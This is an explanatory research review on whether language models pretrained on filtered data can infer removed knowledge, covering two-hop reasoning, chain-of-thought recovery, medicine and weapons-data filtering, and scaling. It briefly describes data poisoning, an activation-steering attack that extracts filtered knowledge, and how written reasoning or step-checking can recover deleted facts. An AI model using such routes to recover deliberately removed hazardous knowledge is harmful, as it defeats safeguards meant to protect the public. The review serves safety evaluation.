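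A chain of thought avoids this problem. Once the model has written "the settlers arrived in the year of the Peterloo massacre", it computes the next token in a new pass from the first layer, with "Peterloo" in its input, and only has to recall the date of the massacre. Evans gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that first writes "1989" then only needs to recall that year's winner, Camilo José Cela.

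In a December 2023 talk, Evans said that if models can combine facts without writing out their reasoning, they may fill in gaps that a developer deliberately left in the training data. If they can't, any new knowledge has to come from written reasoning, so someone can read it and stop the model.

### Facts learned in one direction

Some early evidence of weakness came from inferences that need only one fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about fictitious celebrities, such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each fact. The largest version of GPT-3 produced the right name 96.7 per cent of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1 per cent of the time when given the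 name.

Another set of facts put the name first. Given the name, the model produced the right description half the time, but it never produced the right name when given the description. It didn't assign the right name a higher probability than a random name from the training data. Adding other facts in both orders, as a hint that facts can be reversed, did not help.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time but, given the parent, named the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time, even though they counted one right answer in ten attempts as a success. This is weaker evidence because they didn't know what GPT-4's training data contained.

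The same models can reverse a fact when it is in the prompt. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) reports accuracy on reversed questions of 0.01 after ordinary fine-tuning and 1 when the original fact preceded the question. In the same paper, a model that memorised a set of facts and then practised reversing some of them could also reverse the others. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, improved reversal by training models on text in both directions. They write that the problem otherwise persists even with trillions of training tokens, because many facts appear only rarely.

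The reversal curse makes two-hop inference harder, since the model must have learned each premise in the direction the inference uses. Suppose the only page linking the town to the massacre is the Peterloo article, which ends with the fact that settlers reached Ostermill in the same year. A model asked about Ostermill may then fail to retrieve Peterloo. The curse also complicates testing, because a filtered model that cannot give Ostermill's founding date might still name Ostermill when asked which town was founded in 1819. Evaluators should therefore ask in both directions before concluding that the fact is missing from the weights.

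Shaki and colleagues, who trained only the representations of new labels, had more success. They report that models mostly did better than chance on tests of symmetry (if A equals B, then B equals A) and of chains such as a < b < c, but did not answer every query correctly. The researchers could extract the right answer by trying several wordings. A user could do the same, so one failed question is weak evidence that a model has not made an inference. The researchers' analysis suggests that most of the reasoning happened during training.

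### Two facts learned apart

In his 2023 talk, Evans described an early two-hop experiment. The models learned from separate documents that a made-up company makes a chatbot and that this chatbot always replies in German. The researchers then asked for the company's reply to a question. The models failed completely until the researchers paraphrased each fact 300 times. The models then beat chance, but did far worse than when one fact was enough.

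He also reported that Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether GPT-4 could say which of two famous people was born first. GPT-4 knew the birth years, but it scored barely above chance when all the people were born within the same ten years. When the birth years ranged from 1900 to 1950, it scored 71 per cent.

Balesni and colleagues designed a more controlled test. They invented 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". Each pair had a two-hop question, in this case where Russ's spouse was born. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-4o, on both facts in every pair, with 30 wordings of each fact. For 450 pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question, answered once with written steps and once without. They tested the models on the two-hop questions for the other 243 pairs.

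The models learned the single facts and answered the new two-hop questions well when they could write out the steps, but scored at chance when they could not. In the two models where the researchers could measure probabilities, the right city was no more probable than a city taken from another test question. The 450 worked examples had not taught the models to combine new facts in one pass.

Facts stored in the wrong order can't be the whole explanation. If the facts had ended up in random layers, about half the pairs would have been in the right order, and the models would have answered about half the questions correctly. Balesni and colleagues also tried to force the right order by training earlier layers on the first fact in each pair and later layers on the second, but this made no real difference.

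The models did much better when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the same prompt. They also had some success when one of the facts was real. In this version, Llama 3 8B learned invented facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", and the researchers asked who had created her favourite language. The model knew over 99 per cent of the invented facts and about 65 per cent of the real ones. Without writing any steps, it correctly answered about 20 per cent of the questions that required both. This score is low, but the model can only have got above chance by combining the facts, because nobody had ever written about Nadia Hassan-Virtanen.

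### Why models fail to join facts they know

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the bridge entity has to play two roles. When the model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an answer. To answer a two-hop question, it has to use Hay to look up another fact, and an internal representation that works well for producing a name may work poorly for that lookup.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) found something similar in a small eight-layer model trained from scratch on symbols. The training data included every fact on its own, but two-hop questions about only some of the facts. The model eventually learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had already been the second step of a question in training. On other new two-hop questions, its accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued.

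The model had usually identified the bridge entity correctly by the fifth layer, and the errors arose in later layers. When a model learns a single fact, the lower layers already produce the answer, so the upper layers learn only to turn it into output. A two-hop question requires the upper layers to look up the second fact themselves, but they had never been trained to look up that particular fact. Sharing weights between the lower and upper layers, which effectively sent the text through the same layers twice, largely solved the problem. If developers adopt such designs for large models, silent inference could become much easier.

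This fits what Balesni and colleagues saw. Many sentences on the web refer to a programming language indirectly and then say something else about it, so training may have taught a model to recall the creator of Scala as a second step, but it would not have taught the model to do the same with Hay's birthplace.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment that most resembles filtering, in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. They pretrained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For one group of people, some of the text also joined facts, for example by giving the birthday of someone's friend. For the other group, the corpus contained all the single facts but never joined them.

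With single facts alone, the models answered 97 per cent of single-fact questions correctly, but only about 1 per cent of two-hop questions. Karmim and colleagues then tried nine ways of adding joined facts about the first group. The best raised two-hop accuracy to 76 per cent for people in that group whom the researchers had left out of the later fine-tuning. Two-hop accuracy for the second group stayed at 1 or 2 per cent with all nine methods. The models had learned to join facts about particular people, but not to join facts in general.

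This is encouraging for filtering, at least for inference in one pass. A filter often removes the documents that use two facts about a forbidden subject together, so it may remove the model's practice in combining the facts along with the conclusion. The Ostermill case is less reassuring because the date of Peterloo is well known and appears in many kinds of permitted text. It resembles the Scala experiment, where only the first fact was obscure.

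The largest of these models had 774 million weights, which is small by current standards. Karmim and colleagues argue that a larger model can't make up for missing training examples. They leave open whether the long documents in a real corpus, which often mention related facts together, provide enough of these examples.

### Newer models without written steps

Evans's 2026 reading list recommends starting with recent posts by Ryan Greenblatt, which it describes as "a notable update on past work". The older results may therefore not describe current models.

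*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) gives up-to-date figures for open models with their reasoning mode turned off. Its questions, such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?", were built from chains of real facts in Wikidata, an online database. In one version, the model had to rely on its weights, and the test included only chains in which it could state each fact separately. In another, the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 irrelevant chains. The table gives results for DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron.

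| Facts to join | From memory, all three models | From the prompt, Kimi |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 37–64% | 100% |
| 4 | at most 12% | 81% |
| 6 | 2–6% | 29% |

The models can clearly join two real facts in one pass at least some of the time, but part of the memory score may come from training text that had already joined them. A page about *Jaws* may well mention when Steven Spielberg was born. Detkov and colleagues removed chains in which Wikidata directly linked entities that weren't neighbours in the chain, but two entities with no Wikidata link can still appear on the same web page. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, uses a stricter rule, excluding questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. A filter that catches every page connecting Ostermill with 1819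 removes this shortcut, so a filtered model would probably do worse on a deleted fact than these scores suggest.

Not every model scores highly on facts in the prompt, either. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) gave base models without fine-tuning a very simple two-hop task. The prompt gave three people's birth years and, for each of three other people, which of the first three was born in the same year. The models then had to give the birth year of one of the other people. The best models, with 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens of training, scored only about 50 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text to the prompt removed most of their advantage over guessing.

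O'Brien and colleagues trained slightly smaller models on about half as many tokens. Given a question that required combining two supplied abstracts, their unfiltered model might fail along with the filtered ones, and the test would then be uninformative about the filter.

### Writing out the steps

Someone trying to recover a deleted fact can let the model write out its reasoning. Balesni and colleagues asked the same models the same questions with and without written reasoning, and allowing it raised their accuracy from chance to a high level. Writing the steps puts the first fact into the model's context, where its reasoning is much stronger, without adding any facts to the weights. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* reports 95 per cent accuracy on two-hop questions when both facts are already in the prompt.

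So the failures described above offer much less protection than they seem to. A filtered model that scores zero when it has to answer immediately may still derive the missing fact if it can first write a few lines of reasoning. A developer who tests the model without a chain of thought will miss this.

The model still has to recall the premises correctly. Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, trained several small models on Wikipedia articles and then taught them to write the relevant articles from memory before answering questions that required more than one article. Models that answered without first writing the articles consistently did worse. But the written articles were often wrong. When Llama 3.2 3B had trained on one article at a time, 31 per cent of the articles it wrote under a correct title had the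 wrong content.

Prato and colleagues mainly studied packing, which joins several documents into one training sequence to save computing time. Putting two related articles in each sequence reduced the share of wrong content to 14 per cent. The model's accuracy on one set of questions rose from 56.7 per cent without packing to 68.6 per cent with the best arrangement, which mixed sequences of two and four articles. Packing helped only if the model could read across articles during training. A developer could therefore make inference easier unintentionally by grouping related documents.

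The gains from thinking in ordinary models may also not carry over directly to filtered ones. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes several ways thinking can improve answers to factual questions, including helping a model recall a fact already in its weights and letting it derive the fact from others. The paper argues that recall is the main benefit. A successfully filtered model has no stored copy of the removed fact to recall, so it loses that part of the gain. Thinking could still help it recall the premises, but it would then have to derive the answer from them.

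### Deducing a deleted fact

The most direct test would be to remove a fact, leave its premises in place and ask the model to work it out. Wu and colleagues came close with their invented families. After each attempt at unlearning, they checked which facts the model still held and whether the family rules still implied the target fact.

Gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the chosen text worse, could remove the target alone without a significant loss of other facts. But the premises usually remained, and removing most of them also removed many other facts. Most of the damage was to closely related knowledge. After gradient ascent, the two Llama models kept over 80 per cent of the biographical facts but only about 60 per cent of the other family relationships.

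Wu and colleagues applied the rules themselves instead of asking the models to do so. The deductions are simple enough that a model could probably manage many of them by writing out its steps. A proper test would have to measure this, ideally with reasoning models, which have extra training in working through problems at length.

The models were also unlearned, not filtered, so only some of the findings apply to filtered models. The logic still applies, since "A is B" and "B is C" imply "A is C" however the developer removed the conclusion. But the findings on the loss of other facts do not, because that loss depends on methods that alter a finished model. Unlearning can also hide knowledge without removing it, so an unlearned model that answers correctly after some written reasoning may have remembered the answer instead of inferring it. It may also have learned to use the facts together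 before the unlearning, which a filtered model would not have done.

Filtered models therefore allow a cleaner test. Karmim and colleagues' second group of invented people nearly provides one, since the corpus never combined the facts about them, but the researchers allowed only immediate answers. A further experiment could use examples from the first group to train the models to write out the bridge entity before answering, then ask about the second group. This would show whether written reasoning recovers facts that never appeared in pretraining.

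### Longer chains

In the *ImplicitHop* results, memory scores fell very quickly as the chains got longer. The best model joined two facts correctly 64 per cent of the time. If it had joined each further fact as reliably, it would have got about 26 per cent of four-fact chains right, but none of the three models got more than 12 per cent. Even with the facts in the prompt, two of the three did no better than chance on six-fact chains. When the prompt used the real names, so that the models could use both the prompt and their memory, they scored between 36 and 71 per cent on six-fact chains.

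Written steps slow the decline, but errors still add up. If each of *k* steps is right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the result, the whole chain is right with probability *p*ᵏ. At 95 per cent per step, a chain of four succeeds 81 per cent of the time, a chain of 20 36 per cent and a chain of 50 about 8 per cent. At 99 per cent per step, the chain of 50 succeeds about 61 per cent of the time. This estimate is rough, because errors may cluster and a language model can correct a mistake if it notices one. But it shows why modest improvements in reliability can make long derivations feasible.

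The tests also make the problem easier by indicating which facts to look up. "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" specifies both lookups. "When was Ostermill founded?" does not mention Peterloo, so the model has to find the useful premise among everything it knows about the town. Evans said in his talk that it can be very hard to know which facts to retrieve. If each subject leads to 20 others, there are 160,000 possible chains of four steps. A model can discard most of these as irrelevant, but only if it can tell which are promising, and in a specialised subject some of that ability may come from the deleted text.

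Filtering out a fact that is one or two steps from common knowledge offers little protection against a model that can write out its reasoning. Filtering probably offers much more protection when the missing knowledge is a procedure that takes dozens of steps to derive and the route isn't stated. A user who can check each intermediate result can weaken that protection by stopping errors before they spread, which turns a long derivation into a series of short ones.

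## Evidence from models pretrained on filtered data

A model would need many steps to infer much of medicine or biology from the rest of a corpus. To test whether a model can infer a whole subject like these, researchers have to train one from scratch without that subject. Several groups have done this, and there is little sign that their models inferred what the filters removed. The models' remaining knowledge of the subject probably came mostly from text that the filters missed, though none of the experiments completely rules out inference.

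### French in an English model

GPT-2 was an early model that seemed to recover knowledge filtered from its training data. Radford, Wu and colleagues introduced the OpenAI model, which has 1.5 billion weights, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019). They trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from pages that Reddit users had linked to, after removing pages that weren't in English. They then gave the model pairs of English and French sentences, followed by a new sentence to translate.

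GPT-2's translations from French into English scored 11.5 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human one. That beat several systems designed to learn translation without paired sentences, although the best such system scored 33.5. GPT-2's translations from English into French scored only 5, slightly worse than replacing each word with its French equivalent.

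GPT-2 almost certainly learned French from French text left in its corpus, rather than working it out from English. A language detector found about 10 megabytes of French, and the researchers list some of it, including a remark that the word "perfume" sounds better in French as "parfum" and several phrases that came with a translation. Ten megabytes is only one part in 4,000 of the corpus, but well over a million words. GPT-2 also translated better into English than into French, which fits this explanation because a model translating into English only has to recognise the French words and can rely on its English for the rest.

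Other English corpora also contain stray foreign-language text. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) estimated that six such corpora each held between 300,000 and 406 million non-English tokens, including one that had already been through a classifier meant to remove them. They then tested English models on about 50 languages and compared the results with the amount of stray text in each language and with how closely its grammar resembles English. If the models were inferring other languages from English, similarity should matter a lot. When RoBERTa predicted hidden words, its performance correlated about twice as strongly with the amount of text as with similarity (roughly 0.68 against 0.34). For BERT, the two correlations were about equal on a grammar test.

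These are only correlations. The obvious check is to retrain a model on text that is certainly English, but Blevins and Zettlemoyer think this is nearly impossible at scale.

Google trained its PaLM model on many languages but did not deliberately include translations. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) found over 30 million sentences with translations in its training data, and trained smaller versions of PaLM without them. At 1 billion weights, this lowered the average score for translating widely used languages into English by 7.4 BLEU when the prompt contained no examples. At 8 billion weights, the loss was only 2 to 3 BLEU in several of the tests.

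The larger model relied less on direct examples of translation, perhaps because it had learned to match the languages from separate French and English texts. It may also have made better use of translations that the researchers missed, since their method couldn't detect pairs shorter than a sentence. Either explanation suggests that filtering the training data would be less effective for larger models. But these models were still trained on plenty of French, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of removing a whole language.

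### Medicine removed by document and by word

Rathi and Radford filtered individual words as well as whole documents, partly because of the French that GPT-2 had learned. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to keep the biology that borders on medicine. They set out to remove not only symptoms, treatments and medical devices but also physiology, virology and immunology. They left in psychology, public health and pregnancy.

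They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages, and compared four ways of treating the medical text:

| Version | Treatment of medical text |
| --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | The model trains on all of it |
| Document filtering | The researchers delete every document that a classifier labels as medical |
| Loss masking | The model reads medical words, but training does not adjust its weights to predict them |
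| Token removal | A placeholder replaces each medical word, and training does not adjust the weights to predict it |

Researchers usually measure how badly a model predicts a text by its loss, where lower is better. Differences in loss are hard to interpret. As *Beyond Data Filtering* points out, getting from 10 to 9 takes much less data and computing than getting from 3 to 2. Rathi and Radford therefore converted loss into computing. Suppose that a filtered model trained with an amount of computing C_f reaches a certain loss on medical text. From the results of the unfiltered models, they estimated C_b, the amount with which an unfiltered model would reach the same loss. The slowdown is then

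C_f / C_b

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal.

These slowdowns can be converted into model sizes. Rathi and Radford increased the training text in proportion to the number of weights, so training compute grew with the square of that number. A 30-fold slowdown therefore means that the document-filtered model with 1.8 billion weights predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million. For token removal, the equivalent unfiltered model would have about 22 million weights. That is smaller than any model in the main series, so the 7,000-fold figure seems to depend on extrapolating beyond the measured models. The effect is clearly very large, but its exact size is uncertain.

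Loss is a slightly unfair test of token filtering, because token-filtered models were never trained to produce medical words. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested the largest models on multiple-choice exams. The filtered models scored around chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on subjects outside biology and medicine, but token filtering slightly lowered biology scores.

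The researchers also asked everyday health questions and had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge the answers. The token-filtered models answered correctly 10 or 20 times less often than the unfiltered model (the paper gives both figures). When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained with token removal described a cold as "a lack of heat", apparently using the meaning "cold" has in writing about the weather. The document-filtered model made the same mistake but also listed coughing, sneezing and congestion.

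### Where the leftover knowledge came from

The document-filtered model could have learned about coughing and sneezing from stray medical sentences or by inference from permitted text. Comparing the two kinds of filtering suggests that stray sentences were the main source. Token filtering kept the non-medical text that document filtering kept, plus the non-medical words in the deleted documents, which made up about half of those documents. A token-filtered model therefore had at least as much permitted text to infer medicine from. If inference had been the main source, the token-filtered model should have known about as much medicine as the document-filtered model, but it knew far less.

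Document filtering also left a lot of medical text for models to learn from. According to Rathi and Radford's classifier, only 23 per cent of documents contained no medical words, and 37 per cent were more than a tenth medical. The document filter flagged 18 per cent, so at least 19 per cent of documents were more than a tenth medical and stayed in the corpus. Some of the medical words come from passing remarks, such as a mention of foodborne illness in an article on growing vegetables without soil.

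When the researchers deliberately added errors to the labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective, while further increases had a smaller effect. One would expect this if the models learned a lot from the first few medical words that got through the filter.

The comparison isn't perfect. Replacing words with placeholders may have destroyed some clues, since a sentence with missing words implies less than a complete one. Loss masking leaves the sentences complete, and the model trained that way also did badly, but it was never trained to produce medical words and might have been unable to state what it had inferred. An exam score is also an average over many questions, so a model could work out a few facts and still score badly.

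Rathi and Radford also tested whether a simple classifier could use the models' internal representations to tell medical text from other text. It did nearly as well with filtered models as with unfiltered ones. But when they used their smallest models to tell neurology articles from infectious disease articles, token filtering made the results much worse. Those filtered models could detect that a text was medical without having inferred even the main divisions of medicine.

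Rathi and Radford recognise the possibility of inference. Their classifier detects words about medicine, and they note that some text may improve a model's medical ability without containing any. They suggest filtering text by its measured influence on that ability instead. This would also remove useful clues, if anyone could measure influence accurately enough and with little enough compute.

### Biology removed with and without its neighbours

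*Beyond Data Filtering* compares removing only the target subject with removing adjacent subjects too. The researchers trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, using Wikipedia's own topic classifier to put each article into one category. Their weak filter removed only the biology articles, which made up 3.7 per cent of the text. Their strict filter also removed medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the remaining subjects made up a larger share of the filtered models' training.

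The researchers measured the effect as a compute penalty. A penalty of 95 per cent means that a model trained on unfiltered data could reach the same loss with 95 per cent less compute.

| Test text | Weak filter | Strict filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% |

On Rathi and Radford's measure, the slowdown in biology was about 20-fold when the adjacent subjects were kept and about 25-fold when they were removed. Removing them therefore made the model slightly worse at predicting biology and much worse at the adjacent subjects themselves.

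The extra reduction could mean that the weakly filtered model had inferred some biology from medicine and chemistry, or equally that the medical articles contained biology. An article on a disease may spend several paragraphs on how cells work, and the weak filter would keep them because the researchers assigned each article only one category. They say they expect to find biology in articles with other labels. The strict filter removed both the explicit biology in these articles and the material from which biology could be inferred, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

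Vocabulary is another possible explanation. A model trained on chemistry articles learns which words tend to follow "protein", which lowers its loss on biology without teaching it any biological facts. The models were too small for exams such as WMDP, so the researchers could only measure loss.

The result puts a rough limit on what the adjacent articles contributed by any of these routes, equivalent to about 1 per cent of the computing used to train the unfiltered model. The biology articles accounted for 95 per cent, but 1 per cent is still about a fifth of what remained after the weak filter. A larger model might learn more from the same articles.

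In another experiment, the researchers made the data themselves, so they could measure the effect of missed documents more directly. They had a language model translate simple English children's stories into Spanish, then trained models with 64 million weights on both languages, treating Spanish as the forget domain. Because they knew the language of every story, they could let through an exact share of the Spanish ones. The models' loss on Spanish dropped quickly when the filter missed even a small share. At a miss rate of 1 per cent, about 7 million Spanish tokens got through. As with GPT-2's French, a small percentage of a large corpus was enough for a model to learn some of the language.

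### Anthropic's weapons filter

Both of those studies used harmless subjects. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and compared models trained on equal numbers of filtered and unfiltered examples. With their best filter, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing scores 25 per cent, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

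(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

The other two-thirds may not all be knowledge that the model inferred. Some of it could come from harmful documents that the classifier missed. Chen and colleagues checked a sample of the documents it had flagged and found them to be harmful, but that check could not show how many harmful documents it had failed to flag. Other points may have come from ordinary science that the researchers wanted to keep, or from clues in the answer options, which O'Brien and colleagues found to be a serious problem in the biology part of the same benchmark. The unfiltered model was not far above chance, so a few easy questions could account for much of the remaining advantage.

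Chen and colleagues used a filtering threshold that caused no significant loss on any of their harmless tests, and a stricter one would presumably have removed more. They left it to future work to measure how much of the lost ability a user could restore with prompts or fine-tuning.

### What happens as models grow

Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective with scale. The slowdown grew with model size for both document and token filtering. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were nearly four times as large as Rathi and Radford's largest, and they also scored at chance on O'Brien and colleagues' closed-book cloze test.

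But a growing slowdown doesn't mean that larger filtered models know less about the forget domain. It compares them with unfiltered models, which also improve with scale. Rathi and Radford describe loss as falling with computing C according to a power law, and report that filtering makes the exponent on medical text smaller. If the loss of the unfiltered models is proportional to C^(−α) and that of the filtered models to C^(−β), with β smaller than α, then

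equivalent unfiltered computing ∝ C^(β/α)

slowdown ∝ C^(1 − β/α)

The slowdown and the amount of compute an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered one both grow as long as β is above zero. For example, if β were half of α, training with 100 times as much compute would multiply the slowdown by 10. The filtered model would then predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model trained with 10 times as much compute as the one it matched before. The filtered model therefore keeps improving even as it falls further behind. A developer who worries about a fixed level of ability, such as enough knowledge to help with a weapon, needs to know whether the filtered model will reach that level, which the slowdown alone doesn't show.

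The evidence for the trend also comes entirely from loss. Rathi and Radford tested only their largest models on exams, because the smaller ones scored too low even without filtering.

Research on data poisoning suggests that filtering may be harder for larger models. In a poisoning attack, someone plants documents in a training corpus to change how the model behaves. *Beyond Data Filtering* cites a 2025 finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of planted documents needed stays roughly constant as models grow. If the same is true of documents that a filter misses, larger models need more accurate filters, because they are trained on larger corpora and the same error rate would let more documents through.

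Suppose a model needs 200 documents to learn a fact, and the corpus contains 5,000 documents stating it. A filter that misses 2 per cent of them leaves 100, too few for the model to learn the fact. In a corpus ten times the size, the same filter leaves 1,000. To keep the number below 200, the developer would need a miss rate below 0.4 per cent.

It isn't clear how well the comparison with poisoning holds. An attacker can write every planted document to teach the same behaviour, whereas the documents a filter misses on a subject such as medicine mostly state different facts. A constant number of documents may be enough for one widely repeated fact but far too few for a whole subject. The poisoning result and Rathi and Radford's trend can therefore both be right. A large filtered model could have a huge average slowdown on medical text and still have learned the facts that got through the filter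 most often.

Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous ability from a few missed examples, and they call for tests on models with more than 7 billion weights. They also propose that developers with poor classifiers filter very aggressively, since a large enough model can learn the permitted subjects from the text that remains. This proposal relies on large models learning a lot from little text, which is also what makes missed documents dangerous.

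None of these studies shows how inference changes with scale, although GPT-4 was better at inference than GPT-3.5 in the fine-tuning experiments. The models in the filtering studies were much smaller than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are thought to be, and the researchers didn't have them reason in writing before the exams.

### An experiment that would isolate inference

Searching the corpus can't rule out missed documents. For example, Radford and colleagues checked how much of their test material was in GPT-2's training data by looking for shared runs of eight words, which would miss a paraphrase. To be certain that no document states a fact, researchers need to control the fact itself.

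They could invent several hundred towns like Ostermill and choose each founding date at random. A program would write documents that state the dates, and others that only contain clues, such as anniversary programmes and baptism records. The researchers would mix these into an ordinary pretraining corpus in different combinations and train a model on each:

| Statements of the date | Clues | What the model's score measures |
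| --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | Guessing |
| None | All | Guessing and inference |
| A few | None | Guessing and missed documents |
| A few | All | All three together |
| All | All | What an unfiltered model learns |

The difference between the first two rows is the effect of inference. Because the dates are random and the program wrote every document about the towns, a missed document can't explain this difference. The fourth row matters because clues and missed documents could reinforce each other. A model might not learn a date that appears only once in its training data unless other documents fit that date.

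The researchers would then vary the number of clues, the number of steps between clue and date, and the size of the model. They would also have to let the model write out its reasoning, which Karmim and colleagues did not do in their similar test with invented biographies.

Invented towns are much simpler than medicine, so researchers would also want a test on a real subject. They could combine the two filtering methods by starting from the Wikipedia experiment and using token filtering to remove only the biology passages from the medicine and chemistry articles. If this raised the biology loss as much as deleting the whole articles did, those passages probably explained the articles' effect on the loss. If the loss stayed lower, the model was learning something about biology from the remaining text, and exam questions could show whether it had learned facts or only vocabulary. No classifier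 would find every biology passage, so the result would be less certain than with invented towns.

Researchers can train a model only on text written before a certain date instead of filtering the data with a classifier. None of that text can report a later discovery, so they can then ask the model about one. GPT-2's evaluation relied on the same principle. One of its reading tests came out after the newest pages in its training corpus, so Radford and colleagues could be sure that the corpus didn't contain the questions and answers. The passages that the questions were about could be older, though, and about 15 per cent of the test's news articles were in the corpus.

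Dating a text is easier than judging its topic, but mistakes still happen. A scanned book from 1890 may have a modern introduction, and a library may have catalogued a later edition under the original year. Researchers would also need to choose discoveries that nobody had partly stated beforehand.

If a model pretrained only on text from before a discovery worked out that discovery, it would be strong evidence that models can infer substantial knowledge from pretraining data. A failure would be harder to interpret, because many discoveries depended on new measurements that older text doesn't imply. A success would still need checking, because the people who write the questions know the answer and can easily give it away. One way to check is to show the model theories that turned out to be true alongside rivals that scientists later rejected, all described equally well, and see whether it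 prefers the true ones.

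## What a developer can claim for a filtered model

A developer can truthfully say that it kept certain documents out of training without running any of those experiments, but it needs many of them to support claims about what the resulting model can or cannot do, and which ones it needs depends on the claim.

### Claims in order of strength

The table runs from the claim that is easiest to support to the hardest.

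| Claim | Evidence it would need |
| --- | --- |
| We removed these documents | The filtering rule, and an outside check of the corpus |
| The model fails closed-book tests on the subject | Several question formats, an unfiltered model for comparison, and serious attempts to raise the score |
| It cannot infer the subject from what we left in | Planted facts with known clues, and removal of adjacent data in steps, with written reasoning allowed |
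| It cannot use the subject when someone supplies the text | Open-book tests, including hard ones |
| It gives a user no uplift | Trials in which people attempt real tasks with and without the model |

Even the removal is hard for an outsider to check. O'Brien and colleagues published their filter's code and their models, but withheld the removed documents as a precaution. That seems wise, since publishing them would give an attacker a ready-made collection, but it means only someone the developer trusts could audit the removal. An audit that found no problems would also not cover documents the filter never flagged, and the model might still draw on those to pass closed-book tests.

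A model's score on a closed-book test depends partly on how hard the testers try to raise it. In one attack, O'Brien and colleagues altered their models' internal activity at five layers, tuning the alteration to make each model answer 32 practice questions correctly. On new questions, the attack was surprisingly effective in the multiple-choice format but not in the cloze format, and the researchers suspect that it taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests. They also warn that attacks like theirs give only a lower bound on what someone could extract. A developer whose attacks fail can therefore say that it could not extract the knowledge, which is a weaker claim than saying that the model lacks it.

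A model can fail every closed-book question and still be able to infer the answers. It may need to write out its reasoning, which many tests don't allow, or the testers may not have asked about the facts that are easiest to infer. No finite set of questions can test every way of inferring the filtered information from the text that was kept. But a developer can report which kinds of facts the model failed to infer, from how many clues, and with how much reasoning.

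A model that can't infer a fact may still be able to use it when it appears in the prompt. Nobody can work out a randomly chosen door code from the rest of a corpus, but any model that reads well can repeat the code if it is in the prompt. Filtering therefore doesn't support a claim that a model can't use supplied text, and the open-book result is strong evidence against that claim. A developer who wants to make it has to add another safeguard, such as circuit breaking, and test that safeguard.

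A model that could not understand text on the forbidden subject might still give uplift by helping with the permitted parts of a dangerous project, such as writing software or organising the work. Conversely, a model might understand the history of Ostermill perfectly and give no uplift to someone who was going to read it anyway.

Uplift can also change while the model stays the same, because it depends on what else people can use. O'Brien and colleagues put open-weight models only six to twelve months behind closed ones. If another developer releases an equally capable unfiltered model, the filtered model adds less to what people already have. That makes the claim of no uplift easier to defend without making anyone safer.

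### How developers word their claims

In most public statements, developers say that they filtered the training data, but not what the model lost as a result. In its model card for gpt-oss, as quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI writes that it "filtered the data for harmful content in pre-training, especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". The quoted passage describes the filtering and its purpose, but not which documents OpenAI removed or what the model knows.

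*Beyond Data Filtering* cites documents about Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as further signs that leading developers are adopting the method. But O'Brien and colleagues looked at such statements in 2025 and found that none gave precise details of what the developer had filtered, how, how much, or how it had evaluated the result. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on that study, told Fortune that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic keep their pretraining details private because they worry about competitors and copyright. She didn't doubt that they could filter their data, but said outsiders can't tell whether they do.

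Chen and colleagues disclosed much more about Anthropic's experiments, including the classifiers they tried, the threshold they chose and the scores with margins of error. In their summary, they describe the fall of 2.9 percentage points on WMDP as a reduction "by 33% relative" to the random baseline, which a reader could mistake for the loss of a third of the model's dangerous knowledge. They also don't link the result to any model Anthropic has released.

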